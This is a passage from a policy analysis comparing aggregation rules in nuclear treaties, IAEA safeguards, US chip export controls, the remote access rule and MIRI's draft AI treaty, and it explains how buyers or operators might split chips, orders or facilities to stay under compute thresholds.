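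The negotiators solved this by defining a group. Two or more explosions form a group if no more than five seconds pass between one and the next, and if straight lines of at most 40 kilometers each can connect all the explosives' locations. Because the lines can form a chain, ten charges in a row, each 39 kilometers from the next, can count as one group even though they stretch over 351 kilometers.

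The group's total yield then determines the rules:

- If the total is 150 kilotons or less, no single explosion in the group can exceed 150, so nobody has to measure the explosions separately.
- Above 150 kilotons, the parties must be able to identify each explosion and determine its yield. Under the 1976 arrangements, observers from the other side could come to the site and place equipment near each charge to time the shock wave through the rock, from which they could calculate the yield.
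- Between 500 and 1,500 kilotons, the observers could also set up a local network of seismometers.
- Above 1,500 kilotons, the treaty forbids the group altogether.

A US government analysis in the State Department's historical records explains the third step. The larger the group, the easier it would be to hide an undeclared extra explosion in it, and the local network would help confirm that nobody had. The analysis describes verification as proportional to the possibility of evasion. The protocol that took effect with the treaty in 1990 was stricter and allowed no group above 150 kilotons unless the parties first agreed on specific procedures for measuring each explosion.

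A party could still avoid the group rules by waiting six seconds between charges. Two 150-kiloton explosions would then count as two lawful explosions instead of one 300-kiloton group. This mattered little, because the purpose was to hold each explosion to 150 kilotons, and a gap of several seconds makes the explosions easier to tell apart from a distance.

The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a much narrower window for weapon tests. Explosions at a test site count as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometers across. Their combined yield may not exceed 150 kilotons. Measuring each explosion separately does not raise this limit, although it does for groups of peaceful explosions.

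In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably testing above 150 kilotons. The dispute was over the size of single tests, which American scientists had to estimate from seismic waves that travel differently through different rock. The two governments responded in 1990 with new protocols that provided for on-site measurement. Nobody disputed what counted as one explosion. The group rules had little use, since the Soviet Union carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988 and the United States had stopped earlier.

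### One total for the whole state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states without nuclear weapons to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its agreements with these states are modeled on *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which exempts small amounts of material, much as AI rules exempt small users.

Paragraph 37 lets a state ask the agency to exempt material from inspection, provided that the total exempted across the state does not "at any time" exceed a fixed quantity. The cap is one kilogram for plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Less sensitive materials have separate caps, such as ten metric tons of natural uranium and twenty of thorium.

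Since a kilogram of weakly enriched uranium is much less useful for a bomb than a kilogram of plutonium, the agreement converts everything to a common scale. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium, enrichment is the share of the fissile isotope, uranium-235:

- at 20% enrichment or more, counted weight = weight × enrichment;
- below 20%, counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment².

The two formulas give the same result at exactly 20%, so a state gains nothing by keeping its uranium just below that line. Suppose a state has 500 grams of plutonium, 400 grams of uranium enriched to 90%, and 10 kilograms enriched to 5%. These count as 0.5, 0.36 and 10 × 5 × 0.05² = 0.125 kilograms. The total is 0.985 kilograms, 15 grams below the one-kilogram limit.

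The one-kilogram cap on exempted material covers the whole state, so dividing the material among laboratories, ministries, companies or towns does not raise the limit, and nobody has to decide whether the laboratories cooperate. The cap applies at any time, so a state cannot exempt another kilogram each year while it keeps the old one. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a bomb might be possible, so a state that pooled all its exempted plutonium would have at most about an eighth of that amount.

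Several other provisions support the cap. The state must keep accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency keeps a single inventory for each state, whatever the material's origin. If someone wants to process or store exempt material together with inspected material, inspection has to resume. Exemption requests also come from the government. In the United States, for instance, a laboratory can't obtain an exemption by itself, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*.

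A few gaps remain. Paragraph 36 exempts gram quantities of material inside measuring instruments, with no cap on the number of instruments. The rule for imports is looser because it adds up shipments only within a single year. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and others, an agreement with EU states, requires reports on uranium imported for non-nuclear uses if the shipments total more than ten tonnes in a year, even when each is smaller. A state that imports nine tonnes every year never reaches that threshold.

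The most serious gap was in verification. From the 1970s the IAEA offered states with very little nuclear material a simplified arrangement that suspended most reporting and inspection. States qualified if they stayed within the limits of paragraph 37, but the suspension removed the reports and inspections that could have shown whether they did. In 2005 the agency's board changed the standard text to require these states to report their material and accept inspections.

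### What each rule left to argue about

| Agreement | Parts count together if | Ways left to divide | What a dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty, ships of 600 tons or less | Never | Any number of small ships | Only the size of each ship |
| Vienna Document | One command directs them in the same exercise | Separate commands, names or dates | Orders and plans that the other side cannot see |
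| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | They are within five seconds and 40 kilometers of the next | Wider spacing, which makes each explosion easier to measure | Time, place and yield, which instruments can measure |
| IAEA exemption | They are in the same state | Use of several states | Whether the inventory is complete |

The Vienna Document left the most room for splitting because its test depends on a fact that the regulated state controls and can keep secret. The explosion treaties also needed a rule for which parts belong together, but they used facts that the other side could measure. Their exact figures are somewhat arbitrary, since nothing changes physically at the sixth second, but they are easy to apply. The IAEA exemption applies to a state's total, so whether the parts are connected does not matter. The drawback is that unrelated laboratories have to share one small allowance.

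### Where the comparison with compute fails

Time and distance criteria work poorly for AI. Engineers can pause a training run for months, but nobody can pause an explosion. Networks also join data centers hundreds of kilometers apart, so a rule that counted all chips within 40 kilometers as one cluster would include unconnected neighbors and miss distant data centers that are linked. The US remote access rule uses the network link instead. A link is more like a military command than a distance, because operators can disconnect it before an inspection and reconnect it afterwards, whereas an army would need days or weeks to separate and rejoin its formations.

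Chips are better suited to a state total, since they are durable objects that officials can count, for example in a chip registry. But chips are ordinary equipment with many owners, whereas very few laboratories need plutonium, so a limit of one kilogram for a whole country affects almost nobody. Suppose a large country has 5,000 university labs and small companies with 15 H100s each, just under the limit for one cluster in MIRI's treaty draft. Together, their 75,000 chips could perform about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a day at full speed, more than six times the level at which the draft would ban any training run. Nobody could easily join 5,000 scattered clusters for one run, but a total low enough to rule out that possibility would leave most of the labs without an exemption. A national allowance of 1,500 H100s, for instance, would cover only 100 of them.

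Splitting an activity across several states is also easier with compute than with nuclear material. If eight countries each exempted a kilogram of plutonium, someone would have to ship it across borders to collect all eight kilograms in one place, and the IAEA's agreements require states to report such transfers. Eight countries with exempt chips could connect them without moving any. A company can also rent chips abroad, so the chips and the company using them may be in different countries. The IAEA's model agreement covers nuclear activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A similar clause for chips would cover rented capacity but would sometimes count the same chip in two national totals.

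Inspectors can check nuclear material by weighing it. The IAEA compares the amount that should be present with the amount it measures and reports the difference as "material unaccounted for." Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but a training run leaves no material to measure, and they cannot reliably tell from the finished model how much compute was used to train it. A limit on cumulative training compute therefore depends on records made during the run. In this respect it is closer to the Vienna Document, which relies on what states declare, than to the nuclear agreements.

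## Chip purchases: adding up orders, buyers and time

The best time for an outsider to count AI chips is at the sale, when a maker or exporter hands over a known number of chips of a known type. US export control officials were dealing with split orders long before AI chips mattered. One of their older rules combines an intent rule and an aggregation rule on a single page.

### Small orders of ordinary goods

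US exporters need a license to send many controlled goods abroad, but under 15 CFR 740.3 they can ship low-value orders to many countries without one. The government's list of controlled goods gives a dollar limit for each category that qualifies. Advanced AI chips don't qualify, so the exception matters here only as a model for drafting similar rules.

BIS's published text says an order above the limit "may not be misrepresented as two or more orders" or split among shipments to look smaller. Exporters and buyers also may not "structure or adjust orders" to fit the limit, whether they act together or alone. An exporter may still send a genuinely small order in two shipments. In addition to these rules on intent, exports of one category to the same consignee (the party that receives the goods) may not exceed twelve times the limit in a calendar year, even if the goods travel through several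 intermediaries.

Suppose the limit is $5,000, which makes the yearly ceiling $60,000. A buyer who wants $15,000 of equipment places three orders of $5,000 in one week. The total is far below the ceiling, so only the intent rules can stop the buyer, and officials would have to show that the three orders were really one. If they can't, the ceiling still blocks the thirteenth such order of the year. The ceiling alone would let a buyer use a whole year's allowance in a week, while a patient buyer with plausible excuses could get around the intent rules indefinitely if there were no ceiling.

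Because the ceiling applies to each calendar year, a buyer could place twelve orders in December and twelve in January, totaling $120,000 within a few weeks, without exceeding it in either year. Applying the ceiling to any twelve-month period would close this gap but make bookkeeping slightly harder.

The exception also guards against understating an order's value, which is easier than splitting the order. An exporter must count the selling price or the US market price, whichever is larger, so a discount can't bring an order under the limit. A rule on AI chips avoids the problem by counting TPP, which doesn't depend on price.

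The exception does not help an exporter find out what other exporters have sold to the same buyer. If each exporter adds up only its own sales, a buyer could purchase up to the ceiling from several of them, much as the shop owner in the cash example used three banks.

### A yearly ceiling on computing power

BIS addressed that gap in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with an exception for small buyers. Each ultimate consignee outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (1,698 H100s) per calendar year without a license.

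The ceiling applied to the combined shipments of all exporters, regardless of how many intermediaries handled them. The text defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent that owns the chips, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers between companies inside a country.

Orders could be of any size and number as long as the year's total stayed under the ceiling, which removed the reason to split an invoice. Three separate orders of 900 chips each fall under the 1,000-chip license threshold imagined at the start. With a yearly ceiling of 1,698, the second order brings the total to 1,800 and exceeds the limit, whoever the seller is.

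Someone still had to keep the total, and the Diffusion Rule gave that job mainly to the buyer:

- Before the first shipment and every later one, the exporter had to obtain a signed statement that the buyer had not yet received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception that year.
- The exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the export.
- The exporter had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment with a combined TPP of 3,200,000, about 202 H100s.
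- The buyer had to notify BIS on reaching the ceiling.

The rule's model statement for buyers to sign left out a promise that BIS had described in its introduction to the rule, that the new order would not take the buyer's total past the ceiling. A buyer who already had 1,600 H100s could have signed the statement truthfully before ordering 900 more. The sale would still have broken the ceiling, but the exporter would have had a true certificate on file and perhaps no reason to suspect anything.

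BIS could not easily have added up a buyer's orders itself, because the model statement called for a general description of the goods but no quantity. A buyer who took eight shipments of 200 H100s would have stayed below the level for advance notice each time. BIS would have held eight certificates, but no one would have had to state that the shipments totaled 1,600 chips.

BIS did keep count for a different limit in the same rule. Most countries outside a group of close allies had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP, about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS promised a public dashboard showing how much had been licensed to each country so far. It could do this because it issued the licenses and so already knew the quantities. Chips sold under the small-buyer exception needed no license and didn't count toward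 the allocation. Thirty unrelated companies each buying the maximum under this exception would together have received about 50,900 H100s in one year, more than their country's three-year allocation.

The two limits also treated time differently. The small-buyer ceiling covered the chips a buyer received in a year and reset each January, so a company could have built up almost 5,100 H100s in three years. The country allocation covered the installed total and did not reset. A limit on installed capacity matches the risk better, since an H100 bought last year can still train a model this year, but it is harder to administer because someone has to track the chips that break or move. Under the Diffusion Rule, chips that were lost, damaged, relocated or resold no longer counted, which would have given a country with a full allocation a reason to exaggerate its losses.

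On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also limits remote access to computing power. BIS wrote there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so there is no record of how many buyers would have reached the ceiling or lied about it.

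### Dividing the chip itself

A chipmaker can also do the splitting before anyone places an order, by designing a chip just under the limit and selling more of them.

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, on the scale that became TPP, and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but needed no license because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

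BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023. It dropped the test of data exchange and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters:

performance density = TPP / die area

Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.5. Under the 2023 limits, a data center chip falls in the most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

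A density limit discourages splitting because cutting a chip in half doesn't change its density. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 600 square millimeters has a density of 10. Each half has a TPP of 3,000, which is below 4,800, but it also has half the area, so its density is still 10 and it remains restricted. To get the density below 5.92 at a TPP of 3,000, the maker would have to spread the circuits over more than 507 square millimeters instead of 300, and so pay for about 70% more silicon per unit of computing power.

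*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a notification duty that BIS added for chips a little below the main limits. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling these chips to China. This tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

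Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. That put it 32 points of TPP below the first threshold of the notification tier and about 0.3 of density below the second. Performance density had closed off one way of dividing a chip, but designers could still improve whatever the formula left out. Neither measure counted memory speed, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which helps a finished model answer users quickly. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 after all.

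A second gap is that chips below 1,600 TPP face no density test. Joining very many of these weak chips is expensive and slow, but the limit on each chip does not restrict how many a buyer can join. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this among the assumptions behind export controls that officials cannot check, since they cannot prevent a restricted buyer from combining weaker chips after the sale.

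Under the Diffusion Rule, an exporter notifying BIS about lesser chips would have had to state whether the buyer planned to join them into a cluster, how much computing power the finished cluster would have, and which similar sales to the same buyer BIS had approved in the past twelve months. This would have partly addressed order splitting by letting BIS add up chips across orders and models, provided the buyer answered honestly.

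A treaty that counts in H100-equivalents already converts different chips to a common unit. Measured by TPP, 107 H20s come to just under the 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft begins to regulate a cluster, and a 108th puts the owner over that threshold. Dividing the same computing power among more, weaker chips therefore doesn't help the owner avoid regulation, although the choice of unit still matters if it leaves out something useful, such as memory speed.

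### Smuggling through intermediaries

All these rules depend on the exporter knowing who the buyer is. According to the charges in the criminal cases of 2025 and 2026, this condition was not met.

Operation Gatekeeper is the largest case so far with a conviction. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Newsio's *U.S. Uncovers Scheme to Reroute Nvidia GPUs Worth $160 Million to China* (2025) reports that they and their associates exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, the price in MIRI's notes, that would be around 5,000 chips, or three times the Diffusion Rule's yearly ceiling. The true number is probably lower, because H200s cost more.

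In the same operation, officers arrested two men who each ran a US technology company. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a complaint alleging that one man's co-conspirators bought chips through straw purchasers and intermediaries, and falsely claimed that the customers were American or based in countries where no license is required.

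Prosecutors had charged another four people in November 2025 in a case involving ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* reports more than $3.89 million in payments from China. The government sought forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

The sums grew in 2026. In March, prosecutors indicted three men for conspiring to ship "billions of dollars" worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China (The Washington Times, 2026). A second indictment followed within two weeks, against two US citizens and a Hong Kong national accused of planning to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told the trade magazine CRN that these would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia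 has an interest in saying so, and its statement concerns buyers its checks stopped. Hsu's guilty plea shows that other buyers did get chips.

These defendants allegedly used intermediaries to conceal the chips' destination. They had no quantity limit to evade, because exporting such chips to China required a license for any quantity. But the same arrangement would defeat a ceiling per buyer. If three straw purchasers each sign a statement that they have received fewer than 1,698 H100s, each statement may be true even though the person behind them has collected up to 5,091. An ownership test doesn't help when the owner has lied about who the real buyer is.

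The cases are also weak evidence of how common this is, because they include only the schemes that investigators found. The value of chips in them depends on which schemes were careless or large enough to attract notice.

In November 2026 BIS responded to diversion by requiring exporters to get a license to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Other buyers can't avoid the requirement by splitting orders, but even a sale of a few chips to a Malaysian university needs a license. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

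### What a chip registry would record

A purchase threshold makes sense for a regulator who sees transactions one at a time and has to choose which ones to examine. A chip registry lets the regulator track individual chips instead. The maker registers each chip by serial number when it leaves the factory, recording its type, first owner and location, and the owners then keep the entry up to date.

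With a registry of chip owners, the size of each order no longer matters. A buyer who placed three orders of 900 chips appears as the owner of 2,700, whether the orders went to one seller or three, in one week or over three years. Officials can limit how many chips someone holds without setting a period over which to add up purchases. They also don't have to rely on the buyer's own statement of the total, as they did under the Diffusion Rule, where that was the weak point.

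A chip registry would still leave two thresholds that people could avoid. The registry needs a minimum chip size, or it would have to include every gaming PC, and a maker could design chips just below that minimum. Any rule that uses the registry, such as a license for holding more than 1,000 chips, also has a threshold, which a group could avoid by registering chips under several owners. Officials would need an ownership test to catch this, as they would for orders.

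Other gaps come from what never reaches the registry, or reaches it wrongly.

Makers have already sold large numbers of chips without anyone recording where they ended up. Officials would have to trace these chips through sales records, which gets harder each time a chip changes hands. An owner who wanted to keep some chips off the registry would have the best chance before it opened, so announcing it long in advance would help such owners evade it.

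A registry run by the United States and its allies would not include chips that Chinese firms make for the Chinese market, while one run jointly with China would. Ansari writes that hardware controls are practical now because few companies make advanced chips, but warns that this period is getting shorter.

An owner can falsify records by reporting a chip in Singapore that is really somewhere else, or by reporting a working chip as scrapped. Inspectors can test the entries by visiting sites and reading serial numbers. If 5% of the entries at a large site are false, a random check of 60 chips will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. If only 1% are false, inspectors need to check about 300 chips for the same chance. To confirm that chips were scrapped, inspectors would have to see the remains, or the makers would have to take the chips back.

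Random checks can show whether the registry's entries are accurate, but they can't find a chip that has no entry. Checking that the registry is complete requires other evidence, such as makers' production figures. If a factory makes 100,000 chips and the registry lists 97,000 of them, somebody has to account for the other 3,000. The IAEA makes a similar comparison for nuclear material, but the method depends on access to the factory.

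Hardware built into chips could eventually check the records automatically, for instance by counting a chip's calculations. Ansari reports estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. Existing chips have performance counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and Ansari judges them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

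A registry also records a chip's owner, who may not be its user. A company could own no chips and rent them from five cloud providers. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's hours of use and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold. That works within one provider, but it does not close the gap between providers that Kryś and colleagues describe.

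### Consolidation in MIRI's draft

The fullest treaty text on chips is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It goes further than registration by having the parties locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what owners do with them. One article requires clusters above the 16-chip limit, which the draft calls covered chip clusters, to be brought into declared and monitored facilities.

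In notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, the drafters say a large data center can stay where it is, under private ownership, as long as the national government and the treaty's inspection agency can monitor it. The owner of a small cluster may have to move the chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. International inspectors would oversee each country's search for its own chips.

The drafters think data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find clusters in the lower range, governments would need mandatory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. Purchase records therefore matter most for clusters of between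 16 and a few thousand chips, which the law would cover but nobody can reliably detect from outside.

The draft requires the parties to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters. The drafters considered registering every such chip and sale but decided against it, because they expect few loose chips to remain once the parties have cataloged the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report people who assemble new clusters.

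This choice brings back a purchase threshold, which buyers could avoid by splitting their orders. Under a literal reading, a sale of exactly one H100 would escape the monitoring because it is not above one H100-equivalent. A buyer could therefore get enough chips for a covered cluster through seventeen such sales, for about $530,000. The duty to detect new clusters would still apply, but the draft doesn't require the sales records that would help. Seventeen chips hardly matter, but a state-backed group that did this with hundreds of buyers would be a more serious problem, and registering each chip would expose it much sooner than a tip from an insider.

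The timing of consolidation presents a similar problem. The drafters discuss consolidating in stages, for example data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would let inspectors build up their capacity, but it would also give owners of smaller sites weeks to hide chips. An owner of 12,000 H100-equivalents could use those weeks to split them between two sites of 6,000 and move to a later stage. Officials could prevent that delay by sorting sites by their size on a date before the treaty was announced.

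### Objections on privacy and cost

Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian misuse among the downsides of their plan, though they think the current course carries a greater authoritarian risk. A complete list of chips would show every company's computing capacity, from which a competitor could infer its plans. Governments have more to fear, because a defense ministry might see the list as a set of targets. The drafters mention that gathering chips in declared places would make it easier for other parties to destroy them if a state persistently broke the treaty.

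National authorities could reduce the exposure by keeping owners' names to themselves and sharing only serial numbers, chip types and totals for each site. Inspectors could still check the entries against the chips. But the parties could no longer see when companies in three states had the same owner, so the international registry would lose its main value.

The cost of record-keeping alone looks small for expensive chips. If paperwork came to $50 per chip, it would add under 0.2% to the price of an H100 but about 2.5% to a $2,000 graphics card, which is another reason for a minimum chip size. Moving hardware is a greater burden. A university lab with 24 H100s would have to give up its own machine room, and some countries might need to build more data center space first. The drafters don't consider the move too onerous, because many people already use rented computing power remotely. This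 is convincing for a lab that only needs to run calculations, but less so for a hospital that can't let patient data leave the building or for engineers who study the hardware itself.

Secure monitoring devices on the chips could make consolidation unnecessary. The drafters cite an estimate that these devices would take two to five years to develop, and they think engineers could retrofit older chips in one to two years if someone was already tracking those chips. So a registry would be useful even to governments that reject consolidation, as a first step toward less intrusive monitoring.

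Some critics oppose any limits on chip purchases. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, calls the Diffusion Rule's country limits rationing and argues that they drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. This is a serious problem for any seller that restricts its exports while others do not. A treaty that included both the United States and China would reduce the problem, because buyers refused by chipmakers in both countries would have few other suppliers.

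## Facilities: when separate sites count as one

Rules on facilities count chips that work together. If a chip registry showed that a company owned 800 H100s in one city and 800 in another, inspectors would still have to decide whether these were one facility or two. Drafters have relied on where the chips are, how fast the connection between them is, and what their operators do with them. Executive Order 14110, MIRI's treaty draft and the US remote access rule combine these criteria differently, so each leaves different ways to split a facility.

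### One data center: Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 is better known for its threshold on training runs, but it also required companies to report every large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. The order told the Commerce Department to write a technical definition of such a cluster and supplied one for the meantime. A cluster had to meet all of these conditions:

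- Its machines were in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Together they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second is the capacity of about 101,000 H100s, more than any publicly known cluster had in 2023. The networking condition worked as a chain, like the rule for groups of nuclear explosions. If one machine had a fast connection to a second, and the second to a third, all three counted together.

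A cluster had to meet every condition to fall within the definition. A company with 120,000 H100s split evenly between two data centers could perform only about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at each site, so it had nothing to report, even if fast fiber connected the sites. The order also didn't define a data center, so it was unclear whether two buildings on one campus counted as one data center or two.

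This was a fair description in 2023, when developers mostly trained large models at one site. The electricity shortage that Kryś and colleagues describe has since given them a reason to use several. In September 2024 BIS proposed permanent reporting rules that dropped the single-data-center requirement and raised the networking speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Two sites with a fast enough link would have counted as one cluster, but machines with slower connections would no longer have counted. BIS never finalized the proposal, which lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

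### Any one of three connections: MIRI's covered chip cluster

MIRI's drafters joined their conditions with "or" where the executive order had used "and". *Article II* of the treaty draft, which contains the definitions, treats chips as a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
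- Someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

A cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster, which the owner has to register and open to monitoring.

Under the condition on place, chips can count as one cluster without being connected. The draft's example is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, or 24 chips in total. If a university's physics, chemistry and computer science departments each owned one of those servers, the university would have a covered cluster even if the departments had never connected them. The draft doesn't settle whether the servers would still count together if one department moved its server across the street. The example refers to a building, but "physically co-located" could also describe a campus.

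The bandwidth condition covers sites that are apart but could act as one. It adds up the capacity of the connections between machines, whether or not anyone is using them, so several modest cables can count the same as a single fast one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s so that ordinary people would never exceed it by accident. Almost no home or ordinary office has an internet connection that fast, while AI data centers connect their machines at much higher speeds.

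The condition on joint workloads sets no minimum connection speed, so it covers chips on slow connections if their operators use them for one job. This makes it the hardest of the three conditions to check. An inspector can measure a cable's capacity but needs other evidence to learn what two groups of chips computed.

The sentence defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, but the three conditions explain only "networked cluster". Taken literally, any seventeen H100s in the world would count as a set of AI chips with enough capacity, even if nothing connects them. The drafters clearly did not intend this, since the conditions would then have no effect. Deleting "set of AI chips or" would fix the problem.

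Joining conditions with "or" makes splitting harder but mistakes more common. To stay outside MIRI's definition, an owner must keep the chips in different places, keep the connections slow and never use the chips together, whereas a second building was enough to stay outside the executive order. But MIRI's definition also covers the three departments, which must then register and perhaps move their hardware.

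### Linked data centers: the US remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that exporters needed a license to ship to it. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to export controls, and repeated this in 2014. The firm reads the new rule as narrowing that position without fully reversing it. Renting out a small amount of computing power still needs no license.

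The main provision, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain customers. That limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

A corporate customer counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country on BIS's list D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The user's location does not matter, so a Beijing group's Singapore subsidiary counts but a French company's Shanghai office does not. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a Chinese customer that gets access through a reseller also counts.

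Only capacity that serves these customers counts toward the limit. A data center with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them (11,088,000 TPP) to Chinese companies without a license, while a data center with 800 H100s that served only Chinese companies would need one. The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays. That exemption depends on what customers do with the chips, because the same hardware can run a recommender system or train a language model.

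BIS refers in its summary to "companies" that receive computing power and elsewhere in the preamble to "an entity". The difference matters if three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data center. Together they use 14,256,000 TPP, which is above the limit, but each uses only 4,752,000. The word "aggregate" before the TPP figure suggests adding their totals, but BIS could have said so plainly if it meant that.

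#### What links two sites

Sites count together if they are linked data centers. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that their operators have networked to pool resources, spread work and keep copies of data, so that they run "as a unified whole". The connection can be digital. The two data centers imagined in the first section, with 500 H100s each, exceed the limit only if they are linked, because neither exceeds it alone.

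This test concerns how operators run the sites. It has no minimum bandwidth, unlike the executive order, and no maximum distance. It also doesn't seem to depend on ownership, so two companies that ran their data centers as one would presumably count together.

The description fits an ordinary cloud service better than it fits a training run. Cloud operators commonly keep copies of customers' data at several sites and shift work among them, so a power failure at one does not interrupt the service. A developer training a model across two sites has to exchange the model's updates between them but does not need to balance workloads or keep duplicate data. If a court required all the listed features, the rule could count two sites as one when they only back each other up, and miss two that train a model together. BIS could avoid this by adding MIRI's wording about performing workloads together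 as an alternative.

The rule also counts chips by facility rather than by customer. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of five providers has 3,500 in total, but no provider crosses the limit unless the sites are linked. The rule therefore doesn't close the gap between cloud providers that Kryś and colleagues describe.

#### What the exporter must know

The license requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" when it ships the chips. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. They can therefore find that an exporter had knowledge even if it deliberately never asked about a data center's customers. BIS also requires exporters, data centers and foreign chip foundries to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control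 by persons in the listed countries.

Even a careful exporter may miss a link between sites, because the operator may create it after the sale. For example, one seller might supply 400 H100s to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and another might supply 400 to a data center in Jakarta, before the operator connects the two. BIS covers this case by requiring the owner, operator or other party making the transfer to obtain a license if a data center begins to provide significant computing power to the listed customers after the export. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even for someone who had no part in the original sale. The operator is best placed to know whether its own sites work as one, so the rule is stronger on this point than the cash rule, which depends only on what the bank knows.

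Export regulations normally exempt a foreign-made product if US content is only a small share of its value, usually up to 25%. The rule also removes this exemption for suppliers who know that covered chips will go to a data center of this kind, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule.

#### Services already running, and the comment period

Many data centers were already serving Chinese customers when the rule appeared. Those above the limit must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. Operators can get a license, cut the service to below 12,000,000 TPP, or separate sites so that they no longer count together. Only the last option is splitting, and it lets an operator keep the same number of chips serving the same customers.

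The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, until January 19, 2027. All its additions and revisions are open, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as points for the industry to raise. A few concrete questions follow from the text:

- Do sites have to show every listed feature to be linked, or is one enough?
- Does a data center add its Chinese customers together?
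- How should an operator count a chip that a Chinese customer uses for two hours a day? TPP describes a chip's speed and has no unit of time.

### The three definitions side by side

| | Executive Order 14110 | MIRI draft, original version | US remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What joins chips | One data center and connections above 100 Gbit/s | One place, or bandwidth above 25 Gbit/s, or networking for joint workloads | One data center, or several that operators run as a unified whole |
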